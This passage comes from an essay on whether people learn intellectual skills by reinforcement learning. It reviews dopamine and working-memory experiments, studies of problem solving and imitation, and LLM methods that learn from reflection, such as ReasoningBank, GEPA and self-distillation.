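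If this theory is right, dopamine has something in common with the review that Karpathy thinks people carry out after solving a problem, since both work backward from a success to what led to it. The mouse's version is much simpler, because it compares how often a cue precedes a reward with how often the cue appears anyway, without explaining why a step worked. GRPO discounts a detour that is equally common in right and wrong attempts in the same way.

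Later mouse experiments by supporters of the theory raise a different problem for standard RL. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that the amount mice learn from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards, so they learn as much in an hour with few rewards as in an hour with many. A simple $Q$ rule with a fixed learning rate would learn far more in the hour with many rewards, and so would a language model trained by RL, which is why companies pay for so many attempts.

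Researchers still dispute the theory. Qian and colleagues found that extra rewards weakened mice's response to a familiar cue more when the rewards came without warning than when another cue signalled them. This favours forward-looking learning, because a backward-looking learner should count all the extra rewards against the familiar cue, which preceded none of them. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that the mice may have treated the two cues as alike. Defenders of the standard account can also adjust it. The original theory doesn't predict that dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, but it can accommodate the rise if value grows steeply enough near the goal. Dudhabhate and Costa accept such adjustments, but think that some findings, such as dopamine's role in learning without reward, need a different theory.

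### Dopamine signals that ignore reward

Some dopamine signals seem to teach habits much like those in Collins's model. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right for a reward depending on whether they heard mostly low or mostly high tones. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine followed an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action a mouse took and how strongly the sound had predicted that action. If a sound makes a left turn 50% likely and the mouse turns left, the error is 0.5. The error falls to 0.1 once the turn is 90% likely.

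The signal shrank as the mice learned and grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced a familiar sound. It didn't change when rewards were larger or smaller than usual. When the researchers triggered dopamine release there as a mouse made its choice, the mouse became more likely to make the same choice when it heard that sound again. Triggering the release when the reward arrived didn't have this effect.

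In the team's computer model, a system that learned only from action prediction errors stayed at chance, just as Collins's habit process does. One that learned from reward prediction errors could master the task alone, and the two systems together learned faster. Consistent with this, silencing the tail of the striatum in mice had no significant effect on their choices early in training, but the effect grew once they were right more than about 65% of the time.

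This supports part of Collins's account, since the brain does appear to have a process that strengthens repeated actions regardless of the result. But the mouse model uses RL to find the good actions that repetition then strengthens, whereas Collins's model of people uses working memory. Both could be true, since a person can remember the right key after a single success, while the mice took many trials to learn the sounds.

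Dopamine can also cause animals to learn how events are connected when none of them brings a reward. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine release in rats followed errors in predicting neutral cues as well as reward. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, researchers activated dopamine neurons while rats learned which events went together. The rats learned what the earlier cues led to, without the cues becoming valuable in themselves.

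These results count against the idea that dopamine carries only a reward prediction error. They are less of a problem for Sutton, who never expected reward to supply most of what an agent knows. If dopamine helps to train both the world model and the values, his four-part agent looks a little more like a brain, but reward explains less of what the brain learns.

### Dopamine and memory in people

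Dopamine also affects working memory, so a drug that acts on dopamine can improve learning without improving RL. Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning*, gave 100 people the picture task with two to five pictures at a time. They used brain scans to measure how quickly each person produced dopamine. Each person did the task once on a placebo, once on methylphenidate (a drug for attention deficit disorder that prolongs the action of dopamine) and once on sulpiride (a drug for psychosis that blocks one type of dopamine receptor).

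People were more accurate on methylphenidate and less accurate on sulpiride. People who produced more dopamine appeared to rely more on working memory, and sulpiride reduced that reliance. Methylphenidate seemed to speed up the slow process, particularly in people who produced a lot of dopamine, and each correct answer helped them more on the drug than on the placebo.

The evidence for an effect on the slow process is fairly weak. The link between dopamine production and the RL learning rate on methylphenidate was no longer statistically significant once Westbrook and colleagues corrected for the number of settings they had tested. Methylphenidate also acts on noradrenaline, so any effect may not be due to dopamine alone. Their model also assumed that the slow process was RL, but a habit that grows every time a person repeats the right key would also gain from correct answers. The study does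 show that researchers can't tell from a change in overall performance which process a drug has affected.

Recordings of electrical activity from the scalp give RL somewhat better support. Ging-Jehli, Rac-Lubashevsky and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Electroencephalography Phenotyping Uncovers Distinct Neurocomputational Mechanisms Underlying Learning Impairments Across Psychopathologies*, used the picture task with 255 people, some healthy and some with psychiatric disorders. In their model, working memory and RL cooperate. When there are few pictures, working memory lets people expect the right answer to succeed, so the success causes little surprise and RL learns little from it. With many pictures, people make more mistakes but RL learns faster. Westbrook and colleagues report that earlier recordings had also found that the brain's signs of RL grow faster in the blocks where people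 do worse.

Collins's habit process doesn't obviously predict that, because it responds in the same direction to success and failure. However, researchers find these signals by looking for brain activity that rises and falls with quantities from an RL model, and another quantity that follows a similar course could produce the same match. Yoo and Collins also point out in *How Working Memory and Reinforcement Learning Are Intertwined* that the brain networks for the two processes overlap considerably, so we can't tell from a signal's location which process it belongs to.

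### How defenders of RL reply

Collins and Lowet both took part in the RL Debates, a series that Hadi Vafaii organised at Berkeley in 2025. In the final session, which Sensorimotor AI (2026) summarises, Lowet defended value functions, arguing that they account for both choice and learning and that engineers who build them into machines have had astonishing success. Eli Sennesh replied that engineering success isn't enough to support a scientific theory. He argued that any coherent behaviour maximises some reward function, so a biologist who can choose the function freely can never be wrong. He would accept a version of the theory based on measurable quantities, such as the energy that a foraging animal gains per minute.

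Although Lowet defends RL, he claimed little for it outside engineering. He and most of the other speakers guessed that standard RL explains about 10–20% of biological behaviour. He noted that the basal ganglia take up only 1.5% of the human brain's volume, and said, "I'm not always practicing my tennis serve. Sometimes I'm just walking." The 10–20% estimate rests on guesses by six people, and volume is a poor measure of influence, since a small group of dopamine neurons reaches much of the brain. Still, Lowet's example of RL, like Karpathy's, was practising a movement rather than an intellectual task.

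Collins gave a similar figure but objected to the question because engineers, psychologists and neuroscientists mean different things by "RL". Laboratory tasks also limit what researchers can discover about RL. An experimenter who trains a monkey to look left or right for a reward has already chosen the monkey's goal. Lowet said that nobody had yet designed an animal experiment that avoids this.

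#### Why a better model doesn't rule RL out

Defenders of RL have a stronger reply to Collins's study, and she makes much of it herself. A comparison of models can only rank the ones that somebody has tried. It also favours simple models. Collins scored each one by

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L,$$

where $k$ is the number of adjustable settings, $L$ is the probability that the model gives to a person's actual choices, and a lower score is better. Every extra setting costs two points. If RL is present but has little effect on choices in this task, adding it can make the score worse. Collins tried a model with working memory, habit and RL together. It scored worse than memory and habit alone, but it could reproduce the pattern of repeated mistakes, and so she does not rule it out.

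RL might also matter more in other tasks. Each picture in this one appeared only 10 to 15 times, which may be too few for a slow process to have much influence. *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* warns that the same setting in an RL model can mean different things in different tasks, so a learning rate measured in one game isn't a fixed trait of the person. Collins also mentions some evidence that favours RL. When researchers test people again much later, after working memory has lost the answers, people's choices roughly match what standard RL predicts.

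The network models of Eckstein and colleagues can rule out more, because their learned formula covers every rule that uses the same limited information. A single running estimate for each option, however a person updates it, does not explain choices in their game. A richer memory does, and RL could still be part of it. The experiments make it hard to argue that standard RL is the main way people solve these tasks, but it could still play a smaller role.

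### From dopamine to concepts

Even if dopamine carries a reward prediction error, we would not know that people learn mathematics from it. Nearly all the experiments that changed dopamine directly were done on rats or mice learning about tones, lights and sugar. These experiments show that dopamine can strengthen the link between a cue and what follows it, but nobody has used dopamine to teach an animal a concept.

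A student who finally solves an equation may well get a burst of dopamine, because she did better than she expected. The burst could make her more likely to try the same technique next time. But it would be much the same whether she had understood the technique or copied it by luck. It carries no information about why the technique worked, so that information has to come from elsewhere in the brain. People with Parkinson's disease, after all, failed to learn the weather game but could still remember it.

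Dopamine might also help with thinking less directly, by teaching people how to use their working memory. Westbrook and colleagues draw on a theory in which dopamine adjusts the connections between the cortex and the striatum that control what enters working memory. On this theory, a student could learn from many small successes that it helps to keep an intermediate result in mind and ignore the wording of the problem. RL would then be helping with intellectual work, and this may be the most plausible role for RL in Karpathy's picture of how people learn. The picture task can't test the idea, because the volunteers already know what they need to remember.

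## Experiments on human problem solving and imitation

Volunteers who choose between keys for points have almost nothing to understand. There is far more to understand in puzzles, unfamiliar games and school arithmetic, which people often master within a few attempts. Programs that learn these tasks equally fast start with a lot of knowledge and learn from much more than a reward, as even rats seem to do.

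### Learning before any reward

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every time, a second never did, and a third found none until day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* shows that by day 12 the third group did as well as the rats that had found food from the start. Tolman and Honzik concluded that these rats had already learned the layout but had lacked a reason to use it. Psychologists call this *latent learning*.

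A learner with only a value function couldn't do it. Without food, its forecasts and reward prediction errors all stay at zero, so it learns nothing from ten days in the maze. Once there is food, basic temporal-difference learning moves the change in its forecasts back only one junction per run. This maze had 14 junctions, so the forecast for the first would begin to rise only on the 14th run with food. The rats needed one such run. A learner with a map also needs only one, because it can work out the route to the food from any junction.

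Sutton's four-part agent would have such a map, since it learns its world model by prediction. Latent learning therefore counts against the old view that animals learn only what reward strengthens, but not against RL in the broad sense. Reward may still have played a part, since the rats that never found food also made somewhat fewer errors as the days passed. Getting out of the maze could have been a mild reward that taught the rats the route, and food could then have given the third group a reason to follow it.

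*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) suggests a human version of the test. It conjectures that someone who plays the Atari game Frostbite well could switch to a new goal, such as losing as quickly as possible, with little or no further learning. A player with a model of the game can use it to plan for the new goal, whereas a program that has learned only which moves raise the score would have to start again.

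### Unfamiliar video games

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) studied how 300 people learned 90 simple video games, with each person playing six. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster by sight. Players knew only which buttons they could press and that they should work out the rules. They typically learned a game within a few minutes, or several hundred actions.

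The researchers gave the same games to DDQN and Rainbow, two programs that use RL to learn which actions lead to reward and that explore by moving at random. They measured efficiency as

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{levels in the game}} \times \frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{steps taken}}.$$

In the game Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key that opens the exit. A person who wins all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 0.005. DDQN took 250,000 steps to win two levels and never won the others, so it scores at most $0.4 \times 2/250{,}000$, about 1,600 times lower. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 of the 90 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. It often touched deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them, while people touched them only a handful of times.

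This comparison is lopsided, because adults bring decades of knowledge to a new game and these programs brought none. The programs were still moving at random when most people had finished. Tsividis and colleagues did not intend the programs as a serious account of human learning. They wanted to know what a program would need to close the gap, so they built one called EMPA (Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent).

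EMPA looks for rules that explain what it has seen. The rules specify what kinds of objects there are, what happens when two of them touch, and what ends the game. With ten kinds of objects, there are more than $10^{37}$ possible games. EMPA deliberately brings together objects it hasn't yet seen touch, and it plans by simulating the game under its best current rules. Its efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and higher than people's on about two-thirds.

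EMPA is still a form of RL, but it creates most of its own rewards. It scores an imagined situation by adding up rewards for reaching a goal, reaching a step on the way, and getting closer to either. Finding out what an unknown object does also counts as a goal. When the researchers replaced this directed exploration with occasional random moves, EMPA failed badly on games that require a long sequence of steps before any success. EMPA can value a key without hundreds of wins, because its rules imply that the key opens the exit.

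The program had a lot of help. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture, and it described its rules in the language the designers had used to write the games. It also assumed that the same contact always has the same effect. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work where its assumptions fit less well. Their result shows how useful this kind of knowledge is, but not how people come to have it.

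### Trial and error in the imagination

People who understand a situation may still need several attempts to get something right. *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning* (Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum, 2019) reports an experiment in which 94 people solved puzzles by getting a red object into a green area. They placed one of three tools in the scene, and then simulated physics took over. If the attempt failed, they could reset the scene and try again. People solved 81% of the puzzles and made an average of 4.5 attempts at each, ranging from 1.5 on the easiest to 9.4 on the hardest.

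The team's model of how people do this works in four steps.

1. It picks a movable object and considers placing a tool above or below it.
2. It imagines the result four times, with slightly different collisions, and scores how much closer the red object gets to the goal.
3. It tries the idea for real if the score is high enough. After five ideas without an attempt, it tries the best one so far.
4. It makes high-scoring placements more likely, whether it tried them or only imagined them.

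The last step is a policy gradient, the kind of rule that AI companies use to train language models, but most of the attempts are imaginary and the score measures how close each one came. The model can simulate up to about 20 results before each real attempt, so four or five real attempts could involve 80 to 100 imaginary ones. If this model is right, a person may make nearly a hundred attempts at a problem, mostly in their head, although Karpathy said that a person would never make hundreds.

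The model averaged 4.24 attempts per level, close to the human figure, and tended to struggle on the same levels as people. Its performance was less like people's when Allen and colleagues removed its knowledge of objects, its simulations or its policy gradient. They then tested 50 more people on ten new levels. Removing the knowledge or the simulations again made the model worse, but removing the policy gradient made no reliable difference. The evidence that people imagine results is therefore stronger than the evidence that they use RL to learn from them. A conventional RL program did barely better than chance, even after practising on 4,500 other levels.

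Unlike the model, people also notice when a tool is exactly the right shape for a hole, and they work backwards from the goal. Allen and colleagues devised one level to show this weakness in the model. The player has to catapult a ball over a barrier to hit a second ball. The model solved it only 8% of the time, because knocking a different ball towards the goal was an easier way to raise its score.

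### Learning rules from examples

A reward hardly helps a learner who would almost never guess the right answer. In *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*, Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024) asked nearly 400 people to work out rules that turn one list of numbers into another. There were 100 rules, with up to 11 examples of each, and volunteers typed in a prediction before seeing the correct list. An easy rule turns [1, 3, 9, 7] into [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7]. About half of the volunteers never found a much harder rule, which gives the third, second and first numbers, then a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers.

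At least half of the volunteers learned 54 of the rules within eight examples. Most of those who described their programming experience had none, and they did almost as well as the experts (49% of answers correct, compared with 53%). The chance of guessing a list correctly at random is about 1 in $10^{30}$, so seeing the correct answer can supply up to 100 bits of information, while hearing that a random guess was wrong would supply almost none. The volunteers learned from the correct answers by working out what could have produced them.

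Rule and colleagues modelled this as writing a small program. Their model also has operations for revising programs, which let it memorise the examples, line them up, and put a variable wherever they differ. A rival model with the same basic vocabulary but no such operations found poorer explanations in five million steps than this one found in 5,000. People don't have time for a long search. Half of their answers took less than 15 seconds, and if considering an idea takes half a second or more, even a slow answer leaves time for about 60 ideas at most. With only 20 steps per example, the model still learned at a rate within the human range.

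The researchers had to supply the revising operations by hand, and the model did poorly where they had left one out. It never made a correct prediction for some rules that people usually got right, such as reversing a list or adding up its numbers. People must have many more of these operations and some way to acquire new ones.

#### School arithmetic

Weitekamp, MacLellan and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning*, compared learning programs on two tutoring systems, one for adding and multiplying fractions and one for adding three-digit numbers in columns. They counted how many problems each program needed before it made mistakes on fewer than 10% of steps:

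| Learner | Fractions | Column addition |
|---|---|---|
| RL (PPO) | Never | 30,642 |
| RL (DQN) with worked examples | 11,315 | 9,496 |
| Decision tree with worked examples | 1,944 | 7,816 |
| Two learning mechanisms | 17 | 270 |
| Three learning mechanisms | 20 | 19 |
| Students | About 9–14 | No data |

The program with three mechanisms learns separately how to do a step, where on the page it applies, and when to use it. In column addition, for example, if someone writes 2 under a 7 and a 5, the program infers that 2 is the last digit of their sum and finds that the same step applies in other columns. It uses reward only to learn when to take the step, from right and wrong attempts.

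The tutor marked every step, so sparse feedback can't explain why the RL programs were so slow. Prior knowledge explains part of it. The faster programs could already add, whereas the RL programs started with no information about what the numbers meant. In the fractions task, they had to choose among 2,702 actions, such as writing 137 in a particular box. Weitekamp and colleagues reply that in a similar study, RL still needed thousands of problems even when it was given suitable arithmetic steps.

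The comparison with students is only approximate. The researchers shifted the students' results by six problems so that they and the program would start from the same error rate. Their program also learned column addition from examples that showed which numbers to combine. But these details can't explain a factor of several hundred. The table suggests that people learn arithmetic quickly because they already know useful parts of it and learn each new part separately.

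### Learning by explaining

Psychologists have been testing Karpathy's ideas about reviewing solutions and thinking through books, or something close to them, since the 1980s.

In *Self-Explanations* (1989), Michelene Chi and colleagues recorded eight students thinking aloud as they studied worked examples in mechanics. The students who later solved the most problems had explained the examples to themselves far more often, giving reasons for steps that the textbook left unexplained. They were also quicker to notice when they hadn't understood something. But they may simply have been better students to begin with.

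Chi's team therefore ran an experiment, *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (1994). They asked 14 pupils aged about 13 to explain each sentence of a text on blood circulation, and nobody marked the explanations. Ten other pupils read the text twice. Test scores rose by 32 percentage points among the pupils who explained the text and by 22 among those who read it twice. In 2018 Kiran Bisra and colleagues combined the results of 64 studies and found that prompting people to explain improved their learning by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect.

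This is good evidence for Karpathy's view of reading. A study of 45 five-year-olds by Robert Siegler (1995) gives more mixed support to his view of reviewing one's own solutions. The children had to learn that spreading out a row of objects doesn't change how many there are. All of them found out whether each answer was right. Some also had to explain their own reasoning, which helped little. Those who instead explained how the experimenter had reached the correct answer learned the most. So the children learned less from feedback on results alone than from feedback with an explanation, but they gained more from explaining a correct answer than from reviewing their own.

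People can learn from thinking alone, even though it brings in no new facts. Tania Lombrozo (2024), in *Learning by Thinking in Natural and Artificial Minds*, argues that thinking turns what people already know into a form they can use. For example, most people can't immediately say how many windows their home has, but they can work it out by imagining a walk through it. This is learning by simulation, and Lombrozo also discusses learning through explanation, analogy and reasoning. Allen and colleagues call their model an example of learning by thinking because it turns general knowledge of physics into a plan for one puzzle.

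Thinking can also mislead people. Joseph Williams and Lombrozo (2010) asked people to sort drawings of robots into two types. Those who had to explain why each robot belonged to its type were more likely to find a subtle rule that fitted every robot, instead of an obvious one that fitted three-quarters of them. But in a later study with Bob Rehder, explaining made learning worse when no simple rule fitted every case, because people looked for one anyway. Karpathy sees a similar danger in private reflection. He told Patel that people who spend too long learning from their own thoughts keep having the same ones, and he recommended talking to others.

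None of this fits outcome-based RL, which learns only when it receives a score. It fits better with RL in the broad sense, because an agent with a world model can also learn from simulated experience. Sutton proposed one such method, Dyna, around 1990, and it was one of the inspirations for the puzzle model. But Dyna only simulates the results of actions. This is different from explaining why blood passes through the heart twice, as a student might, and nobody has shown that an agent would learn to do that by pursuing reward.

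### What children copy

Much intellectual learning starts with somebody else's solution, so it matters whether Sutton is right that children don't learn by imitation. He told Patel that infants wave their hands and move their eyes with no example to follow. Nobody can show a baby which muscles to use. He said psychologists know of basic processes for prediction and for trial and error, but none for imitation. He pointed out that "squirrels don't go to school" and considered school a special case that theories of learning should ignore.

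He may well be right about the first weeks of life. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) later followed 106 babies up to the age of nine weeks and tested a wider range of gestures. The babies were no more likely to stick out their tongues after someone had just done so than after someone had done something else.

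The evidence is quite different for children in their second year. Meltzoff (1988) showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a light by touching a panel with her forehead. The babies weren't allowed to try it. A week later, two-thirds of them used their foreheads too, while none did in a group that hadn't seen it. They had learned an unusual action by watching, with no practice and no reward. György Gergely and colleagues (2002) found that babies of the same age also take the adult's reasons into account. When the adult's hands were free, 69% copied the forehead touch. When she was using them to hold a blanket around herself, only 21% did, and the rest used their hands.

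Older children will even copy steps that do nothing. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a prize out of a box, and included pointless taps with a stick. When the box was transparent, so that the taps could be seen to do nothing, the chimpanzees mostly left them out, but the children kept copying them. Psychologists call this *over-imitation*. A learner that wanted only the prize would skip the taps, though a supporter of RL could reply that the children also wanted to please the adult.

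#### Skills that nobody could work out alone

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks that copying without understanding has been essential to human success. Patel put one of Henrich's examples to Sutton: hunting a seal in the Arctic involves many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely. Nobody could reason them all out alone, so people have to copy their elders and perhaps make small changes.

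Another example, from Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), is harder to explain by trial and error. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide. People in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate, wash and boil it, and leave part of it to stand for days. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but the remaining poison does harm over many years. Someone who skipped the later steps would save hours of work every week and notice nothing wrong, so learning from the results she could see would lead her to drop the steps that protect her family from the poison.

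A culture may still find such methods by something like trial and error. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) asked people to make a wheel roll down a track faster by moving four weights along its spokes. Each person had five attempts and passed the last two designs on to the next person. The wheels got faster over chains of five people, but people's understanding of what made them faster did not improve. Good solutions can accumulate when people keep what works, even if nobody knows why it works, which is evidence against the view that intellectual progress always comes from reflection.

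Sutton agreed with Patel's account of Henrich, but called cultural learning "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning, prediction learning". He thinks understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes offers some support for his claim that imitation isn't a basic process. She argues that babies learn to imitate, partly because adults imitate them, which links the sight of an action with the feeling of doing it.

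But a late addition can still account for most of the learning in a particular area. Squirrels don't learn algebra, and children who learn it rely on teachers, textbooks and worked examples at nearly every stage. Even in video games, as Tsividis and colleagues note, people learn faster from watching an experienced player or reading instructions than from playing alone. If Sutton sets school aside, his theory explains little of the kind of learning Karpathy was talking about.

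### Whether people reinforce their thoughts

Students also have to decide which of the things they know to try next, and reward may have more influence here. Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Karpathy's claim on these grounds in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He thinks people do use RL on intellectual tasks, because he predicts himself and others better when he assumes it. He adds that people are smarter about it than pure RL because they also choose their own training data. His evidence is only personal experience, but an old experiment suggests the same thing.

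In 1942 Abraham Luchins published a study of puzzles in which people measure out water with three jars. In one, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the second jar, then pour off the first jar once and the third jar twice. After several puzzles with this solution, people got one with jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The long method works, but so does taking 3 from 23. Most people who had practised the long method used it again, while those who hadn't usually saw the short one. Success had apparently strengthened a way of thinking, even when a better one was available.

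In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests how this could happen by treating thoughts as a kind of action. One part of the brain proposes a thought, and other parts predict how well things will go if the person pursues it. The brain then strengthens promising thoughts and replaces the others. A student who thinks of trying induction on a proof might feel slightly encouraged because induction has worked for her before. She gets this signal within a second, long before she finishes the proof, so she doesn't need Karpathy's hundred attempts. But in this theory too, the brain learns what thoughts are available mainly by predicting the world.

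*What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning?* (2023) gives some support to the idea that people learn how to think from results. Its volunteers could click to reveal information before making a decision, so their clicks showed how they planned. With practice, they planned more where planning was worthwhile and less where it wasn't. Models that learn planning strategies by trial and error changed in the same directions, but they used the best strategies less often than people did in two of the three settings. Where planning was of little use, people also reduced their planning more than the models did, and ended up planning too little.

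#### Goals that people set for themselves

RL also needs a reward, but students don't receive an external reward for each good idea. Gaia Molinaro and Anne Collins (2023), in *A Goal-Centric Outlook on Learning*, argue that people's goals determine what counts as a reward. For example, finishing a crossword is rewarding only to someone who is trying to finish it.

Samuel McDougle, Collins and colleagues (2022) told volunteers that a meaningless picture was the goal for their next choice. People learned which options produced the picture much as they learned which ones earned points, and reaching the goal activated the brain's reward circuits. So people can apparently turn almost anything into a reward by deciding to aim for it.

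This makes RL in thought more plausible, but it also means that thought produces the reward function. A student has to understand a good deal of mathematics before "find a simpler proof" can be her goal, and she has to judge for herself whether she has reached it. EMPA's rewards likewise come from its theory of the game.

#### Emotion as a value function

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever suggested to Patel that people use emotions to judge how well they are doing before they know the result. He recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling emotions after brain damage. The man still spoke well and solved small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever inferred that emotions shape the human value function in a way that evolution built in. He thought emotions work in so many situations because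 they are simple, though they can also mislead people, as hunger does when food is plentiful.

The case resembles that of a patient the neurologist Antonio Damasio called Elliot. A tumour and the operation to remove it had damaged Elliot's frontal lobes. He could still list sensible options for a problem but couldn't choose among them. Frontal damage can harm planning as well as feeling, so his case doesn't prove that the loss of emotion caused his indecision.

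It is also better evidence about decisions than about intellectual learning. Elliot kept the knowledge and reasoning he had before his illness, and the man in Sutskever's story could still do puzzles, but neither case shows whether emotion had helped them acquire those skills. Sutskever thinks that a value function only makes learning faster, and that an RL system without one could eventually do everything that a system with one can.

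#### Separating reward from habit and reasoning

Luchins's result has at least three explanations. Success may have reinforced the long method. People may have fallen into a habit through repetition alone, as in the process that Collins found in her choice experiments. Or they may have reasoned that the next puzzle would probably be like the last. An experiment could separate these if it used puzzles with two equally simple methods, A and B, told people which one to use during practice, and later let them choose. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of choices:

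| What differs during practice | Reinforcement | Habit | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins more bonuses in a lottery | Prefer A | No preference | No preference |
| People use A more often | No preference | Prefer A | No preference |
| A solves more of the puzzles | Prefer A | No preference | Prefer A |

The first row matters most. The volunteers would know that the bonuses depended on a lottery, not the method. If they still came to prefer A, their preference would be hard to explain without reinforcement. The test should include a long delay before the final choices, so that the volunteers can't rely on remembering which method had brought more money.

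If they showed no preference, Byrnes could reply that the brain rewards the feeling of making progress and ignores irrelevant prizes. To test that, researchers would need to change the internal signal just as a person has a particular thought. They have done something similar in rats and mice by activating dopamine neurons with light, but the drugs they can give people act for hours and would affect every thought in that time.

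## Experiments with learning from reflection, self-distillation and simulation

Researchers can train a language model with a new learning method and compare it with RL, though they can't yet change a single thought in a person's head. Since 2025, several such experiments have tested Karpathy's claim that better methods exist. Most of the methods use the content of an attempt, an error message or a worked solution, while outcome-based RL uses only the score.

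### Lessons written in words

Once its training ends, a language model learns only from its context, the text in front of it, and loses what it learned when the conversation ends. Karpathy likened this to a colleague with amnesia. In a May 2025 post that Latent Space reproduces, he wrote that the field was missing at least one major kind of learning, which he tentatively named *system prompt learning*. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. After working through a problem, the model would add a general lesson to these instructions. Karpathy thought much human learning resembles leaving oneself such a note, and that a written review carries far more information than a reward.

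Engineers already write these lessons by hand. Anthropic, for example, instructed Claude to count the letters in a word one at a time before answering. Karpathy wanted models to work out such advice for themselves.

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, built an agent that does something similar. Before each task, the agent looks up lessons from similar tasks and reads them along with its instructions. Afterwards, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded. The agent then writes a few short lessons, which are strategies if it succeeded and warnings if it failed, and adds them to its store. Its weights never change. Ouyang and colleagues gave it about 680 tasks on imitation websites, such as shopping or managing a code repository, one after another and without any correct answers. It completed these shares of them:

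| Model | No memory | Routines from successes only | Lessons from successes and failures | Lessons, comparing five attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 44.1% | 48.8% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 40.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% |

The judge's verdict is effectively a reward, because it determines whether an attempt becomes a strategy or a warning. A wrong verdict could therefore lead to a bad habit being recommended. These results come from comparing different kinds of memory, so they don't show whether written lessons work better than RL.

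Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, made that comparison. Their program, also called GEPA, improves a model's instructions in a loop.

1. It tries the current instructions on a few practice problems and records the reasoning, the error messages and the scores.
2. A language model reads the record, diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the instructions.
3. GEPA tries the new version on the same problems and keeps it only if the score rises.
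4. The next round starts from a version that does best on at least one problem in a larger set, even if its average is lower. This stops the search from settling too early on one approach.

One task was to search for documents in two stages. The original instruction was only to produce a second query from the question and a summary of the first result. GEPA's version was more than a page long and included specific advice that a single score could hardly have conveyed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

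On six tasks with Qwen3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, GEPA beat GRPO by 6% on average and by up to 20%. GRPO used 24,000 attempts, while GEPA used up to 35 times fewer, or roughly 700. This is good evidence that a model can learn more from a few attempts by reading about them than from their scores. It doesn't show how the methods compare with a large budget, because 24,000 attempts is under half a percent of the number DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. GEPA also needs a reward, because it rewrites instructions by reflecting on attempts but uses scores to decide which rewrites to keep.

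#### Why notes may not build skill

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel objects that nobody can gain a new skill by passing notes to themselves. He imagines a student who tries the saxophone for the first time, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to another beginner, who still can't play, however good the notes are.

The objection is strongest for skills that people can't put into words. GEPA's advice about searching works because the model can already write queries, and the advice only has to specify which one. The amnesic patient M.S. likewise solved the Tower of Hanoi once he had a rule he could apply consciously. But advice to look for a useful substitution won't help a model that can't do the algebra.

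Patel also doubts that a model can keep everything it learns in its context. With Llama 3 70B, each token of context takes about 320 kilobytes of memory, so a million tokens would need 320 gigabytes. In pretraining, the same model stored only about 0.075 bits in its weights for each token it read. Patel thinks people, too, compress experience into intuitions, and that this helps them generalise. Karpathy saw the same problem in his own proposal and asked how lessons might move from the instructions into the weights.

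Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* treats the gap as less serious, arguing that a chatbot that can look up past conversations, including the times a user corrected it, already gets much of the benefit of continual learning. Companies offer such memories in their leading products, and Ouyang and colleagues tested models that were among the best of early 2025. But there seems to be no public test of whether written lessons can replace large-scale RL in a leading model.

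### Self-distillation

A model often does better with a hint than without one. *Self-distillation* trains the model to behave as if it had the hint, even when it doesn't. The version researchers have studied most in 2026 works as follows.

1. The model reads a problem and writes an attempt. In this role, researchers call it the student.
2. The model gets extra context, such as an error message, a worked example or the record of a long session.
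3. The same model, now called the teacher, rereads the student's attempt with that context. It writes nothing new, but at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

If $x$ is the problem, $y$ the attempt and $c$ the extra context, a common form of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\;\|\;\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\big).$$

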